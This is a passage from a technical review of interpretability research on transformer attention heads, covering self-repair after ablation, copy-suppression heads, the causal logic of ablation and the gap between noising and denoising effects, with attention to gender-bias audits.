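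The amount of repair also differed between tokens for the same head. The researchers plotted 5,000 individual tokens for several heads of Pythia-410M, including two that the model repairs on average. Even for these two, the repair was far smaller than the direct effect on some tokens. On others it was far larger, so removing the head improved the prediction. Head 20-14 often has a large direct effect, but this effect had no clear relation to the change in the logit.

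Because of this variation, researchers can't use a single factor to correct for compensation. If models always made up for 60% of a loss, researchers could divide every ablation result by 0.4. When removing a head leaves the average gender margin unchanged, the head might have no influence on any prompt, or its removal might lower the margin on some prompts and raise it on others.

### Why other heads take over

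A backup head starts working only when its input changes. Rushing and Nanda tested this in the IOI task by giving the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, which amounts to deleting every component in between. The backup heads then began to move names. They can evidently respond to the same cue as the name movers, but in the normal model the output of one or more components in between stops them.

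The signal that holds backup heads back is most likely the name movers' own output. Rushing and Nanda found heads that become less active when their own output is already in the residual stream. When they tripled the output of head 21-1 in GPT-2 medium and added it to the head's input, the head's direct effect shrank. If backup heads respond the same way to the name movers' output, removing the name movers also removes the signal that suppresses the backups.

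In the undamaged model, for example, backup head 10-6 already attends strongly to the correct name, but Gong and colleagues found that it adds only 0.07 to the margin. After they removed the name movers, it added 0.21. A search based on direct effects in the undamaged model would probably miss this head.

### Rescaling by the final normalisation

Some repair happens even when no later head or neuron changes its output. The factor $s$ in the final normalisation is proportional to the length of the residual stream. Removing a head changes that length, and so changes how much every other component contributes to the model's output.

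To see the effect on its own, take a head H in the last layer of a model where no other component reads H's output. Let $r$ be the final residual stream and $d$ the direction that separates "she" from "he", so that the margin is $m = r \cdot d / s$. Ablation changes H's output by $\Delta h$ and the normalisation factor from $s$ to $s'$. The new margin is

$$m' = \frac{(r + \Delta h) \cdot d}{s'} = \frac{s}{s'}\,(m + \Delta\text{DE}), \qquad \text{where } \Delta\text{DE} = \frac{\Delta h \cdot d}{s}.$$

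Subtracting $m$ gives Rushing and Nanda's formula, here for a margin instead of a single logit:

$$\Delta m = \left(\frac{s}{s'} - 1\right) m + \frac{s}{s'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

The first term is the rescaling of the existing margin, and the second is the rescaled loss of H's contribution. Taking away $\Delta\text{DE}$ leaves the self-repair:

$$\Delta m - \Delta\text{DE} = \left(\frac{s}{s'} - 1\right)(m + \Delta\text{DE}).$$

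When an ablation shortens the residual stream, so that $s'$ is smaller than $s$, the normalisation amplifies whatever is left and offsets part of the loss. Rushing and Nanda expect ablation to usually shorten the stream, because components that favour the same token tend to write in similar directions, and a replacement taken from unrelated text doesn't. They checked one head of Pythia-160M on the tokens where its direct effect was greatest. The ratio $s/s'$ was above 1 on 91% of the tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

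A ratio only slightly above 1 can restore much of the lost logit. If the correct token has a logit of 10 and H contributes 0.5 of it, a ratio of 1.02 gives a self-repair of $0.02 \times 9.5 = 0.19$, more than a third of the loss. Zero-ablating one last-layer head in Pythia-160M caused overcorrection through this effect alone, sometimes raising the correct logit even though the head had been supporting it.

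This problem affects bias margins less, because the ratio multiplies the margin and not the full logits. If the nurse margin is 2 and H contributes 0.5, removing H leaves 1.5, and the same ratio restores only $0.02 \times 1.5 = 0.03$. If H was the only source of the margin, rescaling restores nothing.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers and models, but they treat this as a rough figure. It comes from single logits on the tokens where each head matters most. They also capped each token's share between 0% and 100% because the raw shares were often extreme. They note that the average could partly reflect the roughly 30% of tokens on which rescaling exceeds the entire direct effect. Elsewhere, they describe the 30% average as a share of the repair instead of the direct effect.

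Researchers can remove this kind of repair by keeping the normalisation factors at their original values during the ablation. Gong and colleagues did this in the IOI task and found that the backup heads still showed about 80% of their usual growth in importance. Most of that growth is therefore a response to the loss of the name movers rather than an effect of normalisation.

### Neurons that stop erasing

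McGrath and colleagues had noticed that late MLP layers often suppress the token that earlier layers promote. Suppose head H adds 1.0 to the nurse margin, and a later neuron that responds to H's output subtracts 0.7. If researchers remove H, the neuron stops subtracting, so the margin falls by only 0.3. Because H's direct effect was 1.0, the formula gives a self-repair of 0.7.

Rushing and Nanda ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M and identified, for each token, the neuron that did most to offset the ablation. In most cases this neuron had been lowering the correct token's logit and lowered it less after the ablation, even though the MLP layer as a whole usually raised that logit. They call this reduced suppression anti-erasure.

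A few neurons often account for much of the compensation. In Llama-7B, where the last MLP layer has 11,008 neurons, the most active one made up for at least 10% of a head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases examined. But these neurons change from prompt to prompt, so a researcher can't simply find the erasing neurons once and disable them. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most active on more than 16% of the tokens where repair was greatest. About 40% of the neurons in the layer also shifted slightly, in directions that largely cancelled out.

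Anti-erasure calls for a different reading of the same measurement. When a backup takes over, the removed head was producing most of the effect, and ablation understates its role. When erasure stops, the head never had more than a small net effect on the output, and the direct effect is misleading. The formula gives a positive number in both cases, so a researcher can't use it to decide which measure to believe.

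### Redistribution inside a single head

The last mechanism works within one attention head, and it affects estimates of what makes the head attend where it does. A head first computes a score $a_j$ for each earlier position $j$. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights $w_j$ that are positive and add up to 1:

$$w_j = \frac{e^{a_j}}{\sum_k e^{a_k}}.$$

Since the weights have a fixed total, lowering one score raises all the other weights. For example, in the prompt "The nurse, a midwife by training, said that", a head might give a weight of 0.49 each to "nurse" and "midwife" and 0.02 to the rest. If it copies a signal of 1 toward "she" from either occupation and 0 from anywhere else, its output is 0.98. Removing the score for "nurse" shifts nearly all the weight to "midwife", so the output only drops to 0.96. Testing the words one at a time therefore makes each seem unimportant,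 even though removing both scores brings the output to 0.

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, show that the same thing happens to gradients. Many methods use these slopes as a cheap estimate of what an ablation would do. Let $g_k$ be the slope of the model's output with respect to the weight $w_k$. Raising the score $a_j$ increases $w_j$ at a rate of $w_j(1 - w_j)$ and reduces every other weight $w_k$ at a rate of $w_j w_k$. Adding up the consequences gives the slope with respect to the score:

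$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = w_j \sum_{k \neq j} w_k\,(g_j - g_k),$$

where $z$ is the logit of interest. If two positions share nearly all the weight and carry the same information, the difference $g_j - g_k$ between them is zero, and the other terms are tiny because their weights are. In the example, the slope for "nurse" is $0.49 \times 0.02 \times 1 \approx 0.01$. An earlier component that makes the head attend to "nurse" would get almost no credit. Vig and colleagues didn't face this problem in their study of gender bias, because they replaced all of a head's weights together after the softmax step.

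Edin and colleagues propose three corrections, called Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), that change how the gradient is calculated but not the model's predictions.

- The first correction makes the attention weights more even. It divides the scores by a "temperature" of 2 before recomputing the weights for the gradient. In the example the weights become about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09, and the product in the formula rises from 0.01 to 0.04, leaving aside a constant factor.
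- The second treats the final and intermediate normalisation factors as constants, which removes the rescaling effect.
- The third prevents double counting where the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. If the input is 3 and the model multiplies $4 \times 3$ by $5 \times 3$, the result is 180, but the gradient estimates that setting the input to zero would lower it by 360. GIM divides the gradient by two at such points.

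The researchers looked for redistribution in seven models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They found it in every input, on average between 65 and 1,200 times per input, depending on the model and dataset. These counts depend on the thresholds they chose for counting a weight as large and two contributions as similar. In such cases, removing the two largest scores together consistently had a greater effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one alone, which is more direct evidence of redistribution.

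On a benchmark for finding circuits in models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, GIM had the highest average on one of the two measures and roughly matched the best earlier method on the other. These results are little evidence about redistribution itself, because the temperature correction contributed least. In a related test that scored the words of a prompt, the score for Gemma-2 2B on a set of yes-or-no questions was 0.59 with all three corrections. It fell to 0.53 without the temperature step, 0.37 without constant normalisation, and 0.09 without the division by two. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the temperature step assumes any change will affect all the similar positions together, which may be false. For an audit of what happens when only the word "nurse" changes, the smaller estimate is the right one.

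### Evidence from newer models

Much of the detailed evidence on backup heads comes from GPT-2 small, but Gong and colleagues also tested eight models from six other families, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They studied induction heads, which continue a sequence that has appeared earlier in the text. In each model, they started from an incomplete circuit, removed its main induction heads, and identified the heads that then became more important. In all eight models, adding these heads to the circuit improved it more than adding random heads did.

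A stricter comparison gave a weaker result. In three of the eight models, adding the next-strongest induction heads, chosen without removing anything, did as well or better. Importance does shift between heads in these newer models, but for induction the heads that gain importance may often be ones a researcher would have found anyway.

### Why would a model repair itself?

A finished model never loses a head in normal use, so parameters that help it cope with the loss seem wasted. Dropout can't fully explain this ability, since McGrath and colleagues found strong compensation in models trained without dropout, but it might still increase the effect in models trained with it. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training could have a similar influence on its own, because if an update occasionally breaks a component, a network that tolerates the damage has an advantage. They call this "natural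 dropout" and present it as conjecture, without experimental evidence.

Self-repair may instead be a by-product of how researchers interfere with the model, rather than an ability the model has. Rescaling is a clear case, because it follows from the arithmetic of normalisation. Rushing and Nanda suspect that other instances are similar, because ablation can put a model into internal states that no real text would produce. This explanation fits the IOI backups less well, because they respond in proportion to the damage and keep most of their response when the normalisation is held fixed.

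Rushing and Nanda propose the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer improves a running prediction of the next token. On this view, several heads in different layers can do the same job, such as moving a name. The first head to encounter the cue does the job, and its output signals to later heads that the job is done. If researchers remove that head, the cue remains and a later head acts on it. No head needs to exist specifically for repair, since the later head does what it would do whenever the job was unfinished.

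The experiment that moved the residual stream supports this hypothesis, as do the heads that respond to their own output and the "backup" heads that also move names in ordinary text when nothing is missing. But some heads become more active when their own output is already present, which the hypothesis doesn't predict. Rushing and Nanda also observed informally that induction heads don't seem to be repaired, and they note that the IOI heads that steer attention away from "John" belong to a specialised chain that other layers can't easily duplicate. They call the hypothesis speculative, and it covers some heads at most.

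*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) provides indirect evidence that models can tolerate damage without being trained to. Small transformers trained only on clean number sequences could still often predict the next number when some of the earlier ones were missing or wrong. Disabling heads in a single layer, even all eight, made little difference to this ability on average. Garg and Beck stress that recovering from a damaged prompt is a different problem from recovering from a missing head. In both cases, though, the information seems to be spread widely enough for the model to manage without one of its sources.

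If iterative inference is even partly right, repair should be strongest for late heads that write a particular word to the output, since many heads can do that, and weakest for earlier heads with a specialised role. This would make biased heads harder to find, because the heads that Chintam and colleagues selected for gender bias in GPT-2 small are mostly in the last four layers, where the name movers and all eight of their backups also are.

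## Why do some heads work against others?

The last layers of GPT-2 small also contain two heads, 10-7 and 11-10, that work against the correct answer. In the sentence about Mary and John, they attend to "Mary", as the name movers do, but lower the score of her name. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why training a model to predict the right word could produce heads like these, and it covers ordinary text as well as the IOI task. Head 10-7 lowers the probability of words that the model is about to copy from earlier in the text. This can improve predictions because such copies are often wrong, but in the IOI task the copy is right, so the head works against the correct answer.

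### Copy suppression, step by step

In the prompt "All's fair in love and", components in earlier layers predict "love" again because it has already occurred. Head 10-7 responds to that prediction by attending back to the earlier "love". It then adds a vector to the residual stream that lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war". The head can do this without any information about the right answer.

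McDougall and colleagues tested the last two steps on the head's weights. For each token in the vocabulary, they first computed what 10-7 would write if it attended only to that token. In 84.7% of cases, the token was among the ten whose logits fell most. They then fed the head a prediction of one token and computed which token it would attend to most. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the head would attend most to the predicted token.

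To find out how much of the head's behaviour this accounts for, they stripped away everything else. They kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and kept only the part of that output that lowered the logit of the token in question. They compared the result with removing the head's direct effect altogether:

$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{stripped}}}{D_{\text{removed}}},$$

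where $D$ is the average distance (KL divergence) between the model's normal next-word probabilities and its probabilities after the change. On a large sample of web text, the stripped-down head preserved 76.9% of the effect.

That figure fell to 45% when the researchers instead measured the absolute change in the model's prediction error. The same stripping preserved more than half the effect of many other heads in the last three layers, though none scored as high as 10-7. It is less clear what triggers 10-7 than what it outputs. When the researchers recomputed the head's attention using only the directions that stand for predicted words, they recovered just 25% of its effect, or 61% after some adjustments, so something else in the residual stream helps determine when the head acts.

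### Less to suppress

Removing the name movers removes much of the signal that the negative heads respond to. They attend less to "Mary" and lower her logit less, so the margin regains part of what it lost. McDougall and colleagues measured this by comparing the direct effect of each later head $c$ on the margin before the ablation, $x_c$, with its direct effect afterwards, $y_c$. The head's share of the repair is

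$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}.$$

The two negative heads together account for 39%. This fits Gong and colleagues' finding that heads outside the official list of backups supplied half the compensation, although the two figures come from separate experiments.

When the name movers are gone, backup heads raise the margin by attending more to "Mary" and promoting her name, while negative heads raise it by attending to her less and so opposing her name less. The self-repair formula doesn't distinguish the two cases, but we can tell them apart by the later head's direct effect in the undamaged model, which is clearly negative for an opposing head and near zero for a typical backup.

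McGrath and colleagues show why the distinction matters with a toy model. A component receives an input $u$ and outputs $x = u$. Later components add $f(x, u)$, so the final output is $y = x + f(x, u)$. If $f = -x$, later components erase everything the first one adds, and $y$ is always 0. If $f$ is 0 in the normal run and $u$ whenever $x$ is missing, later components replace what is lost, and $y$ is always $u$. Setting $x$ to zero changes neither output, but if $u$ were a stereotype, it would reach the output only in the second case.

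An opposing head can have a backup too. When head 10-7 lowers a word's score, it weakens the prediction that would trigger head 11-10. If researchers ablate 10-7, that prediction stays strong and 11-10 suppresses the word more than usual. Testing opposing heads one at a time can therefore understate how much opposition a model contains.

### Why would training produce opposition?

Copy suppression applies only to words already in the text. The late MLP layers that McGrath and colleagues studied oppose predictions more broadly, including answers that come from memory. When the researchers ablated an attention layer that promoted the answer, suppression across the MLP layers followed the same pattern but was weaker. This is roughly what would happen if those layers subtracted a share of what the heads had added. McGrath and colleagues suggest that such layers respond to the model's own computations,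 so looking for their meaning in the prompt may be a mistake.

One possible reason some heads oppose others is that training penalises overconfidence heavily. A model's training loss on each word is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose the model raises the probability of its top prediction from 0.90 to 0.99. If the prediction is right, the loss falls by about 0.10. If it is wrong and the true word had all the remaining probability, the loss rises by 2.30. In this example, the extra confidence reduces the average loss only if the top prediction is right at least 96% of the time.

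McDougall and colleagues have some evidence for this explanation. Most heads in GPT-2 small concentrate probability on fewer words and make the model more overconfident, while the negative heads do the reverse, 10-7 most strongly. But better calibration could be a side effect, and the researchers offer two other theories. Early heads may learn to copy words too readily, because most words are more likely to appear once they have already appeared, and negative heads may correct this. Alternatively, negative heads may correct a tendency to predict the current token again, which GPT-2 has because it uses the same vectors to read tokens and to score them. This last theory can't fully explain copy suppression, since the researchers also found a weaker form in Pythia models, which use separate vectors. They call all three theories speculative.

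### Memory against context

Heads 10-7 and 11-10 appeared again in a study of prompts that contradict something the model has learned. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-2 small on 10,000 prompts of the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model ranked the false word from the prompt above the true one in 96% of cases.

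The three name movers, heads 9-6, 9-9 and 10-0, were among the heads that most strongly promoted "Google". Heads 10-7 and 11-10 supplied 70% of the total contribution toward "Apple". They also attended mainly to "Google", and they helped "Apple" by suppressing "Google" rather than promoting "Apple". When Ortu and colleagues ablated both heads, the share of true answers fell from 4.1% to 0.7%. Multiplying the two heads' attention to "Google" by five instead raised the share to about 50%. A similar change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised it from 30% to 50%.

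Heads 10-7 and 11-10 evidently suppress copying in general, which favours the truth only when the text to be copied is false. Since the results above would also fit heads that promote truth, *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changed the prompts so that the first sentence stated the truth, and strengthened the same heads again. If the heads opposed only falsehoods, this should have made little difference. Instead, GPT-2 small gave the true answer less than 90% of the time with the heads' attention multiplied by five, and less than 70% with it multiplied by ten. Pythia-6.9B also fell below 70% at ten, usually producing a filler word such as "the" or "also".

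The original prompts had also made the heads look better at recovering facts than they are. In 62% of the GPT-2 small prompts, the subject contained the right answer, as in "Microsoft Office 2007". With attention multiplied by ten, the model gave the true answer to 71% of these prompts but to 23% of the others. Much of the apparent recall was therefore probably copying from the subject.

The opposition is also less concentrated in at least one newer model. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main results in GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B and then tried Llama 3.1 8B. Disabling Llama's main copying head or boosting the two heads that most favoured the fact had only a mild effect, with true answers rising from 15% to 22%. Either more components do this work in Llama, or direct effects are a poor guide to which of its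 heads matter. Rewording the prompt can also be about as effective as strengthening the heads. When Dotsinski and colleagues turned the second sentence into a question, GPT-2 small's share of true answers rose from 5% to 50% with no change to its heads.

### Do any heads restrain stereotypes?

There is little evidence on why some heads work against others in social behaviour. Vig and colleagues found many heads that reduced their measured effect of gender in GPT-2 small, but they didn't work out what those heads do. Head 4-6 was among the three heads with the largest effects in the usual direction, even though it attends to the anti-stereotypical candidate. Its attention alone doesn't show that it opposes the bias, because a head can attend to a word and make the model less likely to predict it, as the negative name movers do. The heads to which Yang and colleagues gave negative scores may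 also work against others, but those scores don't show what a head responds to.

Copy suppression lowers the probability of words that have already appeared, so it can't reduce the stereotyped prediction of "she" after "The nurse said that". After "He is a nurse. The nurse said that", it could strengthen the stereotype by making "he" less likely. Its effect on pronouns may be small in any case, since "it", "its" and "their" are among the tokens that head 10-7 suppresses least.

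In 2026, two studies came closer to finding a restraint on bias. Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, asked Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to play a character and choose between two social groups, for example by saying whether men or women are more trustworthy. An answer counted as unfair if it picked a group and as fair if it declined or hedged. In each model, Alam then zeroed ten heads that had scored highly on fair answers but not on unfair ones. Out of 80 questions, 8 answers in Qwen and 13 in Llama changed from fair to unfair, and none changed the other way.

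Those heads help prevent stereotyped answers in this test. But a fair answer here is essentially a refusal, and Alam thinks the heads probably carry information about refusing rather than about stereotypes. They might carry the same information for a question about which of two football teams is better. The experiment therefore doesn't identify a head that detects a stereotype and writes against it.

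The other study, *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026), concerns the part of CLIP that processes images. Removing one head lowered gender bias overall but slightly raised age bias for pictures in the "guard" category. Removing several heads that the researchers had linked to age also raised age bias slightly, by 0.009 on their scale. Effects this small could come from heads opposing one another or from a general disturbance to the model.

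### Telling a counterweight from a damper

A head that lowers "she" after "The nurse said that" might counter stereotypes, favour "he" everywhere, or temper every confident prediction, as the late MLP layers seem to. A few more prompts would distinguish these possibilities. The table shows how each kind of head should affect the pronoun the model prefers, which is "he" for the engineer and "she" in the other rows.

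| Prompt | Counters stereotypes | Tempers all confident predictions | Suppresses copying | Always favours "he" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The nurse said that" | Lowers it | Lowers it | None | Lowers it |
| "The engineer said that" | Lowers it | Lowers it | None | Raises it |
| "My sister said that" | None | Lowers it | None | Lowers it |
| "She was late. My sister said that" | None | Lowers it | Lowers it | Lowers it |

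The sister prompts matter most because "she" is correct there and no stereotype is involved. Suppose a head reduces every margin by a fifth. With it, the nurse margin is 2.0 and the sister margin is 4.0. Removing it raises them to 2.5 and 5.0. A researcher who tested only the nurse prompt would see stereotyping increase and might conclude that the head counteracts stereotyping. The head does reduce the nurse margin, but it weakens the model's use of grammatical gender in the same proportion.

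Real heads may not fit a single column. In Pythia-6.9B, Campregher and colleagues found that head 24-5 favoured the false word from the prompt when the answer was a place and the true word when it was a language. Its average contribution across all prompts was only 0.03 logits, with a standard deviation of 0.78, so a search based on averages would have missed it. Researchers could similarly miss a head that strengthened stereotypes about some professions and weakened them about others, unless they examined the professions separately.

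## What does ablating one head prove?

Backup heads and opposing heads both change what an ablation measures. A constructed model with one of each makes the arithmetic easy to follow.

On the nurse prompt, head P adds 2.0 to the bias margin. Backup head K adds 0.2, or 1.6 if P's output is missing. Opposing head S sits in a later layer and cancels 40% of the total from P and K. Nothing else affects the margin, which is therefore $0.6 \times (2.0 + 0.2) = 1.32$. The table gives the result of setting one or two heads to zero.

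| Heads removed | P adds | K adds | S adds | Margin | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0.2 | −0.88 | 1.32 | |
| P | 0 | 1.6 | −0.64 | 0.96 | −0.36 |
| K | 2.0 | 0 | −0.80 | 1.20 | −0.12 |
| P and K | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.32 |
| S | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 2.20 | +0.88 |
| P and S | 0 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.60 | +0.28 |

P's direct effect is 2.0, more than the whole margin, but removing P lowers the margin by only 0.36, or 27%. If the researcher has already removed K, removing P lowers the margin by 1.20, or 91% of its original value. All three figures are correct measures of how much bias P causes, so attributing 27% of the bias to P means little without saying what the other heads are doing.

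Ranking the heads by the effects of single ablations is also misleading. S has the largest effect, although it produces none of the bias, and P's effect is less than half as large. A developer who removed the two heads with the largest effects would raise the margin from 1.32 to 1.60.

Removing P and K separately lowers the margin by a total of 0.48, but removing them together lowers it by 1.32. Gong and colleagues found the same pattern in the IOI task, where ablating GPT-2 small's three name movers together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

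### Two rocks and one bottle

Ablation relies on a counterfactual idea of causation, which Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces to the philosopher David Lewis. Lewis proposed in 1973 that one event causally depends on another if the first occurs when the second does and would not occur without it. Ablating a head tests the second half of this condition by checking whether the bias remains without the head.

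The condition can fail when causes are redundant. In an example that Mueller takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If both rocks hit at the same moment, either one alone would have broken the bottle, so its breaking depends on neither throw. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it if hers had missed. Mueller classes backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption. Heads P and K are a partial case of it, since P's output keeps K mostly inactive.

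The model would be overdetermined if P and K instead each wrote 1.6 regardless of the other, and a later layer passed on at most 1.6 in total. Removing either head would then change nothing, while removing both would eliminate the margin. Mueller considers redundancy common in neural networks but acknowledges that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated this simultaneous kind in a large language model. Components that do the same job usually add their effects, so removing any one of them changes the output.

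Mueller suggests that in cases of preemption, single ablations find the active cause and miss only the backup cause, but this holds only when the backup is too weak to make up for the loss. If K wrote 2.2 whenever P was missing, removing P would leave the margin unchanged at 1.32. P would then score zero in a search, even though it produces most of the bias, while K would still score 0.12.

Mueller argues that ablation can miss partial causes even though heads have effects of every size, unlike bottles, which either break or don't. Researchers usually keep only the components whose effects exceed some threshold, which reduces each effect to a yes or a no. With a threshold of 0.5 in the original example, the circuit would include neither P nor K, though together they produce the entire margin. Mueller also argues that a quicker search doesn't justify missing a few causes, because models may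 encode some kinds of behaviour more redundantly than others. If stereotypes were encoded more redundantly than grammar, for instance, ablations would understate the role of heads in stereotyping more than in grammar.

Philosophers have no settled rule for dividing responsibility between P and K. In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Dyrkolbotn (2017) writes that a key challenge in finding the causes of a complex event is that some factors are neither necessary nor sufficient by themselves. Dyrkolbotn also argues that the two main theories in one formal tradition violate a principle that a theory of causes should respect.

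Even when each step in a chain depends on the one before, the last step may not depend on the first. In another of Hall's examples, a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. Similarly, an early head might supply P, but not K, with the information that the prompt is about a nurse. P's output would depend entirely on this early head, but removing the head would lower the margin by only 0.36 because K would compensate.

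A researcher can avoid this problem by measuring the early head's effect on P's output instead of on the margin. Mueller did something similar in Pythia 70M, a very small language model. Earlier work had found an attention feature in layer 3 that helps the model continue a numbered list, but had not found what produced that feature. Mueller used the feature's own activity as the target and found a chain of earlier features. Some responded to single numbers, later ones to sequences of numbers, and still later ones to increasing sequences.

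Mueller also recommends injecting a component's output where it is normally absent, as well as removing it where it is present. Injection would catch the overdetermined version of P and K, because either head's 1.6 is enough to produce the full margin. It wouldn't reveal a dormant backup, since K's output on the nurse prompt is only 0.2. More generally, Gong and colleagues proved that a perfectly dormant backup can match an irrelevant head in its output, its gradient and the effect of ablating it alone, so no score based on these measurements of the intact model can distinguish the two.

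### Noising and denoising measure different effects

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) works out how much the other components affect a patching result. It starts from the four runs possible with two prompts and one component. To apply this to P, suppose that P, K and S all add nothing on the engineer prompt, and that K adds nothing unless the prompt mentions a nurse.

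| Prompt | Source of P's output | K adds | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Nurse prompt (normal run) | 0.2 | 1.32 |
| Nurse | Engineer prompt (noising) | 1.6 | 0.96 |
| Engineer | Nurse prompt (denoising) | 0 | 1.20 |
| Engineer | Engineer prompt (normal run) | 0 | 0 |

Noising takes the nurse run as its base and measures how much of the margin disappears. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the result the natural indirect effect:

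$$\text{NIE}_P = m(\text{nurse}) - m(\text{nurse},\ P \leftarrow \text{engineer}) = 1.32 - 0.96 = 0.36.$$

Denoising takes the engineer run as its base and measures how much margin appears. They call this the pure indirect effect:

$$\text{PIE}_P = m(\text{engineer},\ P \leftarrow \text{nurse}) - m(\text{engineer}) = 1.20 - 0 = 1.20.$$

The interaction effect is the difference between the two:

$$\begin{aligned}
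\text{INT}_P &= m(\text{nurse}) - m(\text{nurse},\ P \leftarrow \text{engineer}) \\
&\quad - m(\text{engineer},\ P \leftarrow \text{nurse}) + m(\text{engineer}) = -0.84.
\end{aligned}$$

It follows that

$$\text{NIE} = \text{PIE} + \text{INT}.$$

The equation is an identity, so it holds for every component of every model. The interaction measures how much P's effect changes when the rest of the model is also processing the nurse prompt. Here it is negative because K compensates for P in the nurse run but not in the engineer run. Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe the pure indirect effect as the one that runs only through the component, because everything that bypasses P keeps its value from the engineer prompt. The 0.36 is as valid as the 1.20, and it is the figure an auditor needs to predict what would happen to the nurse margin if a developer removed P.

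Researchers use "natural indirect effect" in two ways, and naming the base run removes the ambiguity. Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) defines the effect with the treatment held at its reference value. If the nurse prompt is the treatment and the engineer prompt the reference, this is the denoising result, 1.20. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele calls that quantity the pure indirect effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow VanderWeele and use "natural indirect effect" for the noising result, 0.36. The formula Vig and colleagues used for gender bias has Pearl's form, but they treated the nurse prompt as the reference, so their base run was the nurse run.

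Pearl also showed that direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear models but not in general. In the example, changing only P in the engineer run adds 1.20, and changing everything except P adds 0.96. These sum to 2.16, but changing everything adds 1.32. The excess of 0.84 is again the interaction.

### When do the two agree?

Let $\delta_H$ be the change in a head's output between the two prompts, and $\delta_B$ the change in everything else in the residual stream at the point where the head writes. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

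$$\text{INT} = \delta_H^\top\, C\, \delta_B ,$$

where $C$ is a matrix of second derivatives. It measures how sharply the response of the score to the residual stream bends, averaged over the region between the four runs. The interaction vanishes if either change is zero, or if the effects of the two changes simply add up. They add up whenever the rest of the model behaves linearly over that region.

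For P, the formula reduces to single numbers. Let $p$ be P's output, and let $c$ be 1 on the nurse prompt and 0 on the engineer prompt. If K writes $c\,(1.6 - 0.7p)$, which gives the values in the example, the margin is

$$m = 0.6\,\big[\,p + c\,(1.6 - 0.7p)\,\big].$$

The second derivative with respect to $p$ and $c$ is $0.6 \times (-0.7) = -0.42$. Between the two prompts $p$ changes by 2.0 and $c$ by 1, so the interaction is $2.0 \times 1 \times (-0.42) = -0.84$, as before.

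S contributes only the factor of 0.6. Without K, noising and denoising P would both give 1.20, even though P's direct effect is 2.0. Opposition that removes a fixed share of the signal therefore creates no interaction, but it makes both patching results smaller than the direct effect.

The formula also implies that the interaction is small when the prompts' internal states are very similar. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's 144 heads by each of the two effects and computed the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order.

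| Task in GPT-2 small | Contrast between the prompts | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| IOI | The two names trade places | 0.919 |
| Gender bias, from Vig and colleagues | Gender | 0.603 |
| Greater-Than (a later year must follow an earlier one) | The starting year changes to 01 | 0.513 |
| IOI | Unrelated names, none repeated | 0.509 |

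On the gender-bias task, the ranking of heads depends considerably on whether a researcher noises or denoises. The top heads may still be the same, because a correlation over all 144 heads gives the many with tiny effects as much weight as the few with large ones. The disagreement can be greater in larger models. The correlation was 0.15 for IOI with unrelated names in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for Greater-Than in GPT-2 XL.

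According to Vaidyanathan and colleagues, Vig's group saw little interaction between attention heads on WinoBias because swapping "she" for "he" barely changes the prompt. The explanation is plausible, but such a small change can also miss part of the mechanism. When the names in the IOI sentences trade places, both versions still contain a repeated name, so heads that detect repetition have no difference to respond to. All four of the circuit's induction heads then fall outside the top 26 in the noising ranking. When the names are replaced with unrelated ones, one of these heads, 5-5, ranks second.

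Researchers can also underestimate how much components interact by testing their methods on artificial models. Tracr compiles simple algorithms into transformers, so researchers already know the circuits in these models. In 99 of 129 such models, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction for any component and prompt pair. A method that assumes components are independent could score well on these models and still fail on a trained language model.

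### The same head, ranked first and twelfth

The IOI task shows how large the interaction can be for a single head. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of prompts, each made up of a normal sentence and one with unrelated names. In the table, a positive number means the head pushes the model toward the correct name.

| Head | Role in the IOI circuit | Denoising (base run: unrelated names) | Noising (base run: normal sentence) | Interaction |
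|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9-9 | Name mover | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 |
| 9-6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
| 8-6 | Steers attention away from "John" | −0.021 | 1.214 | 1.236 |
| 5-5 | Induction head | 0.020 | 1.082 | 1.062 |
| 10-7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | −1.249 | 0.365 |

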